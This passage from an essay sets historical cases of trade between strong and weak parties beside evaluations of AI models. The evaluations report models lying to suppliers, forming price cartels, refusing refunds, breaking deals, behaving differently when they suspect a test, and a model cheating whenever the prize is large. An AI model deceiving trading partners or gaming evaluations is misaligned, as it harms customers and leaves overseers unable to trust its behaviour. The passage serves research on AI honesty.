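Valuable trade didn't guarantee peace either. Candela and Geloso point out that the fur trade was more than 20 times as large in places such as Quebec and New England as in Acadia, a French colony in what is now Atlantic Canada. Wars were frequent where the trade was larger, but the Acadians and their Mi'kmaq neighbors lived in peace for over a century.

The peace between the Acadians and the Mi'kmaq lasted even as their relative numbers changed greatly. The Acadians grew from 500 people in 1671 to about 16,000 in 1755, while the Mi'kmaq fell from perhaps 3,000 before European contact to fewer than 2,500. Candela and Geloso think the peace lasted because neither side had a strong government. No distant taxpayers would pay for a war, and both communities made decisions by near-unanimous agreement, so a few people who wanted land couldn't commit everyone else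 to fighting for it. The Mi'kmaq also knew the country better and would have been hard to defeat.

The Acadians could also get land by building dikes and draining coastal marshes, which left alone the woods where the Mi'kmaq preferred to hunt. The two groups therefore competed for land much less than settlers and Native nations did elsewhere. This may matter as much as the weak government, and it is less encouraging for people who need the same land and energy as AIs.

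The peace ended in 1755, when British forces began deporting the Acadians. New England settlers wanted their farms, and Britain paid for the operation.

### Villages that traded with armed caravans

Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied people who could neither fight a stronger trading partner nor get away from it. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans traveled inland from the coast of Angola to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and was better armed than the villages it visited. Villagers couldn't protect themselves with a boycott, because the caravan could come back and rob them. Leeson's explanation for the trade therefore doesn't depend on reputation.

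The villagers kept little worth stealing. They left rubber in the forest until a trader had paid for it, and the trader might then wait months or years for delivery. Traders usually paid in goods such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which villagers used up before anyone could take them back. The debt also gave traders a reason to protect a village from other caravans, since dead villagers couldn't repay it. Thompson later applied this kind of credit arrangement to AI.

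Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travelers. The best evidence in them is that credit from traders to villagers hardly appears in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but became common as ivory, rubber and wax replaced them. This fits the explanation, because villagers could leave rubber uncollected so that raiders had none to steal, but this didn't protect them from raiders who wanted slaves.

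Villages that held their wealth in livestock and slaves were easier to rob, and they demanded tribute from traders before doing business. Leeson interprets the tribute as a kind of insurance premium. Suppose trade is worth 100 to a caravan once the goods arrive, and robbing the village is worth 60 now. A caravan that discounts the delayed trade at δ = 0.9 values it at 90, so it would pay up to 30 in tribute. A caravan with δ = 0.5 values the trade at 50 and robs the village instead.

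If a robbery costs the village 100 and one caravan in five is a robber, a tribute of 25 from each of the other four covers the loss. If three in ten are robbers, the village would need about 43 from each of the others, which is more than they would pay.

Many of the travelers were traders themselves, so they may not have reported every robbery. Even so, the case is good evidence that the weak can sometimes trade with the strong. The trade depended on the villagers having goods that the traders wanted, and on the traders being unable to force the villagers to work.

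From the 1890s, agents of the Belgian king Leopold II in the Congo Free State took villagers hostage until their families brought in enough rubber. World demand for rubber was growing, so these people's work had become more valuable just as their treatment became far worse.

### The East India Company's allies

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, originally bought cloth in Bengal with silver. In 1757 it agreed to make Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengali army, ruler of Bengal in return for large payments. It did so, then replaced him three years later after he fell behind on the payments. It soon went to war with his successor, and by 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

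The Company went on exporting cloth, but it now paid for much of it with Bengali taxes. *From Negotiation to Coercion* (2007), by the historian Om Prakash, describes how weavers lost the ability to bargain and to sell to competing buyers. The Company's agents made them accept advances and deliver cloth for less than the market price. Credit had given African villagers some protection, but these advances tied the weavers to a single buyer. The Company still wanted their cloth as much as before, so their treatment got worse because of the Company's power, not because their work had lost value.

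Conquerors often left local elites with some of their property. Assadi said on the AXRP podcast that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles until 1948, and that Aztec royalty became Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to govern. But these families were useful to the conquerors, so these cases are weak evidence that people with nothing to offer would keep their property.

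Being useful to a stronger power did not always protect a weaker one. The rulers of Awadh, in northern India, had been allies of the East India Company for decades and had lent it money, but the Company annexed their state in 1856, citing bad government. Anger at the annexation contributed to a huge rebellion the following year. After the rebellion, the British saw how dangerous it was to make other princes fear annexation. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, it therefore promised to respect existing treaties with Indian princes and largely stopped annexing their states.

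### Tasmania

Assadi accepts that the British conquest of Tasmania comes closest to what people fear from AI. But he argued on AXRP that AIs and people would be in a different position, because in Tasmania the technological gap was enormous from the start, the two sides had never shared a system of property, and the Tasmanians had no government the British could negotiate with.

Lyndall Ryan's *Tasmanian Aborigines* (2012) describes early trade in which Aboriginal people supplied skins to seal hunters in return for dogs and food, although sealers also abducted women. The sheep farmers who spread across the island in the 1820s had less reason to trade, because they wanted the hunting grounds and convicts did much of their work. Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014) describes the fighting that followed, which killed more than 200 colonists and at least 600 Aboriginal people. The colonists'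 losses were not enough to stop the conquest.

From 1830, the government also negotiated through its envoy George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made an agreement that would let them return to their own country. The government instead kept about 200 of them on Flinders Island, where most died. Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, and many of its members descend from women who lived with the sealers.

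If Reynolds is right, the British and the Aboriginal Tasmanians made a deal even though the Tasmanians had no formal government. The British broke it once the Tasmanians had stopped fighting and had almost nothing the British wanted to buy.

### Peace that outlived a trade

Historians and economists often choose cases like these because the outcome was extreme, so the cases can't show how often trade leads to peace. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), by the political economist Saumitra Jha, compares many South Asian towns instead. Some had been ports in the Middle Ages, when Muslim merchants dominated Indian Ocean trade and both Hindus and Muslims profited from it.

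Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were about a fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as otherwise similar towns, even though their populations were more mixed and Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' dominance two centuries earlier. Merchants might have settled in towns that were already peaceful, so Jha also used the locations of natural harbors, which made some towns more likely to become ports whatever their people were like.

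Tolerance outlived the overseas trade. Jha attributes this to the local organizations and customs that the trade left behind, rather than to the memory of old profits. These helped Hindus and Muslims do business together, so the two communities still had other ways to gain from each other. Evidence from households suggests that these organizations and customs still affect which jobs people take. But the difference between the former ports and other towns shrank. The former ports had been a fifth as prone to riots as other towns, but between 1950 and 1995 they were about half as prone.

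Jha argues that tolerance developed where each group offered something that the other couldn't easily copy or steal. Muslim merchants belonged to religious and trading networks that stretched to Mecca, which a mob couldn't take over even if it burned their warehouses. People may find it harder to keep such an advantage over AIs that can learn their skills. If AIs and people built shared institutions while trade was still valuable, those institutions might last for a while afterward. But the towns Jha studied don't show that they would survive once one side needed nothing from the other.

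### Expected trade and war

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that expectations about future trade matter more than the amount of trade today. A country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying them. If it expects to be cut off, the same dependence gives it a reason to attack. Japan, for instance, bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked that December.

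Copeland's theory agrees with the repeated-game models, in which only future trade gives a party a reason to behave well. But Japan expected less trade because its supplier had stopped selling, and it still badly wanted the oil. An AI that no longer needed human labor would have no reason to go to war over it, though it might still want people's land or power stations. The theory applies more directly to an AI that depends on people for chips. A threat to cut off the supply might make the AI behave, but it might also make it attack while it still could.

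Copeland relies mainly on case studies of great powers, and it is hard to know what leaders expected. Statistical studies of trade and war have produced conflicting results. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found fewer military disputes between countries that traded more, using data from 1950 to 1985. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied the years from 1870 to 1938 with a different measure of trade and found that close economic ties made disputes more likely.

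*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, used data from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. Countries with many other trading partners have less to lose by fighting one of them. Similarly, AIs that traded mostly with one another would have less to lose by fighting humans.

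### Disagreement on the stronger side

The stronger side in these cases was always made up of humans who disagreed with one another, which sometimes made its promises worthless. In the 1780s, General Josiah Harmar's troops evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, but more settlers kept coming. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes a similar gap between policy and practice throughout the Indian wars, and notes that many army officers blamed settlers for provoking massacres.

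Disagreement within the stronger side could also help the weaker side. The law that authorized the removal of Native nations from the Southeast passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, although the ruling didn't save the Cherokees. The British politician Edmund Burke led a prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, partly over his treatment of Indian rulers. Hastings was acquitted after a seven-year trial, but he had to answer for his treatment of people who couldn't punish him themselves.

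Copies of one AI model might disagree with each other much less than these people did. That could make them better at keeping a treaty, since no copies would ignore the group's orders the way settlers ignored their government's. But if the copies decided to break the treaty, there might be none among them who would object.

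## How current AI models behave in repeated dealings

AI models already play repeated games and run small businesses, though none has yet had the kind of power over people that the East India Company had over the weavers of Bengal. Researchers can read what the models write along the way, often including their reasoning. This sometimes shows whether a model that fails to keep a deal is being dishonest or just disorganized, which is hard to tell about an eBay seller who never ships an order.

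### Prisoner's dilemmas between models

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three early OpenAI language models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play games with a fixed number of rounds against each other and against simple programmed strategies. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma. If a partner cheated even once, GPT-4 cheated in every remaining round.

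This is close to the grim trigger strategy, which deters cheating well but works badly when accidents happen. If one delivery in a hundred goes astray, a partner who never forgives will end the relationship after about a hundred deliveries. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that three models on the whole cooperated more than people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that betrayed them at different rates. The models behaved differently from one another, even in the same game with the same instructions.

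Neither result shows whether the chance of meeting a partner again affects how a model behaves. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied that chance in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments, mostly alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase, and those that scored badly died out. The chance of the game ending after each round was 10% or 25% in most tournaments and 75% in one. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

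These chances correspond to a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With the payoffs of the monthly sale, honesty can earn more than cheating at the first two but not at the third. Google's Gemini models behaved most like the selfish player in the theory. They exploited trusting partners and cheated more when the game was likely to be short. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when the game would probably end after one round, so they did badly among hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to cooperate again after a partner cheated.

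Some models cheated more when the game was expected to be shorter, while others hardly changed. These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and their training data included a great deal about this game. A model that plays grim trigger might have worked out that the strategy is advantageous, or it might be repeating what textbooks say. The models' written reasons are some evidence against mere repetition, because they often discussed how long the game was likely to last, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found that this reasoning influenced their choices.

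### A year with a vending machine

Newer models have taken longer tests in which nobody tells them they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Andon Labs tests AIs by having them run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a year to run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model has to find suppliers, haggle by email, set prices and answer complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business.

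The model knows when the year will end and has been told that only its final bank balance will count, so goodwill is worth nothing to it on the last day. Sales depend on things like price, weather and season. If they don't also depend on how the model has treated earlier customers, withholding a refund can't hurt the business, and a model that cared only about its balance would have as much reason to do it in the first week as in the last.

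In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised $3.50 to a customer named Bonnie who had complained about an expired Snickers bar, but never sent it. Claude World, a fan site, quotes the model as reasoning that "every dollar counts", though the sum was roughly 0.04% of its average year-end balance of about $8,017. It could have kept the money just as easily by refusing her request. Inc. reports that the model also lied to suppliers about exclusivity, colluded with rivals on prices and took advantage of another player in a desperate situation.

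Its successors showed no steady trend in honesty. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Opus 4.8, released two models later, as better behaved but less profitable, though it still sometimes joined price cartels. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5, another new Claude model, had partly returned to the earlier behavior. Fable 5 told a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor that didn't exist. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

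The next model, Claude Opus 5, made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also competed in the arena version of the test, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements there, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one.

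Some of these agreements were to keep prices up. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model that breaks such a deal cheats its rival but helps its customers, so the count is a better measure of how far models can trust each other than of how they treat people.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models that came out later. Models often misremember prices, so the testers called a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose. All three models lied by this standard. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid a distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had been paying these lower prices. It also said it had bought from the distributor for months, when it had been about three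 weeks.

The table shows how much several models earned and how they behaved.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up supplier bids, proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
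| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

The most and least profitable models in the table were both honest. Skill at finding suppliers and haggling probably affects profit much more than lying does, but a lie can still get a model a lower price. Six days into one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched the false price.

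That lie came with 359 days left, so the models don't lie only near the end. Researchers would have to count lies by month to find out whether the models lie more as the end approaches. Even then, they might not learn much about reputation, because a supplier can't easily check what a competitor charges. A selfish trader would tell this kind of lie at any time of year if it was unlikely to be found out.

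Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended on how easy the misconduct was to detect rather than on how much harm it did. If so, the model may have been calculating its chances of being caught. But the same pattern could also arise without any calculation, if developers had punished obvious fraud during its training and missed subtler kinds of deception.

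Vending-Bench offers only a little evidence on how models treat a partner who has become weak. Opus 4.6 exploited a desperate player. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor buy stock from it, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship" in which it would control the supply. The East India Company made its weavers dependent in much the same way. A better test would shrink one customer's orders month by month, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the model's service to that customer got worse.

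The test's instructions may encourage models to lie, but they don't make lying necessary, since GPT-6 Astra took the same test, never lied and earned the most. Claude World quotes an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the final balance, and a model might reasonably treat the test as a game in which bluffing is allowed, like poker.

### Shops with real customers

When AIs have sold things to real people, those people have often taken advantage of them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic later ran the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, on newer models. Futurism describes a similar trial at a newspaper, where the AI started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and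 a live fish.

The AIs in these shops needed protection from their customers more than the reverse. This partly supports Salib and Goldstein's concern that AIs have no recourse when people cheat them. But it is weak evidence about whether the prospect of future business keeps an AI honest, because a shopkeeper that gives away its stock isn't pursuing its own interests very well.

The stakes are also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines that the company monitored for deception and for scams against customers. More than 500 people had spent a little over $14,000 at them, or about $28 each. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales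 and lost $177. Customers rarely need such products twice in a year, so these sellers have almost no repeat business to lose, and reputation could keep them honest only through reviews that strangers read.

AIs have also traded on people's behalf. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a marketplace where Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents represented 69 employees, listed more than 500 items, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In markets that mixed Opus 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item than those with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less.

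The average deal was worth about $22, so a better agent improved the price by more than a tenth. The people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice that they were at a disadvantage. This can happen without anyone cheating, so a reputation for honest dealing wouldn't protect people from it.

Reputation also works only if buyers compare sellers. Microsoft researchers tested this in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated economy in which AI agents order from AI-run businesses on behalf of customers. They reported in November 2025 that the agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. If buyers' agents choose this way, a seller has little to gain from a good record.

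### Whose reputation it is

A shopkeeper who cheats a customer will still be the same person next year and will bear the consequences. If an AI cheats, the consequences could fall on the copy that did it, on every copy of that model, or on the company that made it.

A copy of an AI model often has nothing to lose by dealing dishonestly. In Vending-Bench, the copy writes to suppliers as Charles Paxton of Vendings and Stuff, and competitors in Vending-Bench Arena also use pseudonyms. When the simulated year ends, the copy's work is finished, and it doesn't keep its profits. The next run begins with suppliers who have never heard of it, so how it treated its own suppliers has no effect on anyone's later trade.

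If customers knew which model they were dealing with, all its copies could share a reputation, which might make honesty much more attractive. In the monthly sale at δ = 0.9, cheating brings an extra 2 today, and future trade is worth 18. A single copy with a 1% chance of being exposed would expect to lose only 0.18, so it would cheat. But if exposure ruined trade for a thousand copies, their total expected loss would be 180. A copy that cared about the others as much as itself would be honest as long as the chance of exposure was above one in 9,000.

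But a model's reputation doesn't last long. Andon Labs reported on Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, Opus 5 had taken the test by early August, and Andon Labs reported on Opus 5.5 in late September. At that pace, a model is the newest of its line for about two months. Companies often keep selling older models for a while, but if a model lost its customers once its successor arrived, it would have about a 50% chance each month of losing its future trade. In the monthly sale, that would reduce δ from 0.9 to 0.45, which is too low to make honesty worthwhile.

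If the parties traded every day instead, the same rate of replacement would leave δ at about 0.98, and honesty would still be clearly the better strategy in small sales. That δ would be too low where the prize is large, since peace in Salib and Goldstein's game needs a δ above 0.9994.

A model might care about its successors' trade as well as its own, which would make replacement matter less. If its successors shared its goals, it would have good reason to care about their trade. But a misaligned AI can't count on that, since its developers will try to train the misalignment out of the next version.

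Customers have a similar problem, because a model's record may not reliably predict how its successor will behave. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every arena game, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always decided against it. OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. Andon Labs had cited earlier GPT models as its example of success without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers.

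The company's reputation lasts much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI can lose customers for years if their models cheat people, so both have a selfish reason to train models to be honest. This may well be the strongest effect that reputation has on AIs today. But it works through the company's interests, not the model's. If a misaligned model didn't care about its maker's sales, they would restrain it only to the extent that the company could detect its cheating and retrain it.

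Human businesses have a partial solution to this. The economist Steven Tadelis, in *What's in a Name?* (1999), treats a firm's reputation as something its owner can sell. An owner about to retire has a reason to protect the firm's reputation to the end, because a buyer will pay for it. An AI that could own property might stay honest in its last months if it earned something from the record it passed on. Today a model gets nothing for passing a good reputation on to the next version.

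### Models that suspect a test

Even consistently honest behavior in these trials would be hard to interpret, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how sure the model was.

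Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was being tested on Vending-Bench. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model remembered details of the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also traded timidly, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices and haggling weakly, and finished twelfth. Its behavior in this test is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat suppliers it believed were real.

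Telling a model that it is being tested can change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

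However, a model that suspects it's being tested doesn't always behave better. During Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. The same model had called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" but later pursued it. So researchers can't assume that models are less honest in real life than in tests, since some might be more honest with customers they believed to be real.

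Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internal activity to measure how often suspicion of being tested affects what the model does. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of its test transcripts, and Opus 5 did so in 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this influence made the models' behavior better or worse, or by how much.

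Suspecting that it is being tested could keep a selfish AI honest, much as concern for its reputation would. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an opportunity to cheat is a test, and that it would lose 50 units of value if it failed, perhaps because its developers would retrain it. If it would gain 5 units by cheating undetected, its expected gain is 4.5 and its expected loss is 5, so it stays honest. If it would gain 5,000, its expected gain is 4,500 and its expected loss is still 5. It would have to be about 99% sure that the opportunity was a test to turn it down. An AI like this could pass thousands of tests with small stakes and still cheat the first time it could gain a lot.

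No current model has had to choose between trading with humanity and taking what humanity owns. Even the most successful model in these trials ended its year with an average of about $15,500 in simulated money, in a business that belonged to somebody else. Researchers could simulate a larger prize, such as control of a country's power stations. But a larger prize would probably make the simulation less believable to a capable model, so the model's choice would be weaker evidence of what it would do if the prize were real.
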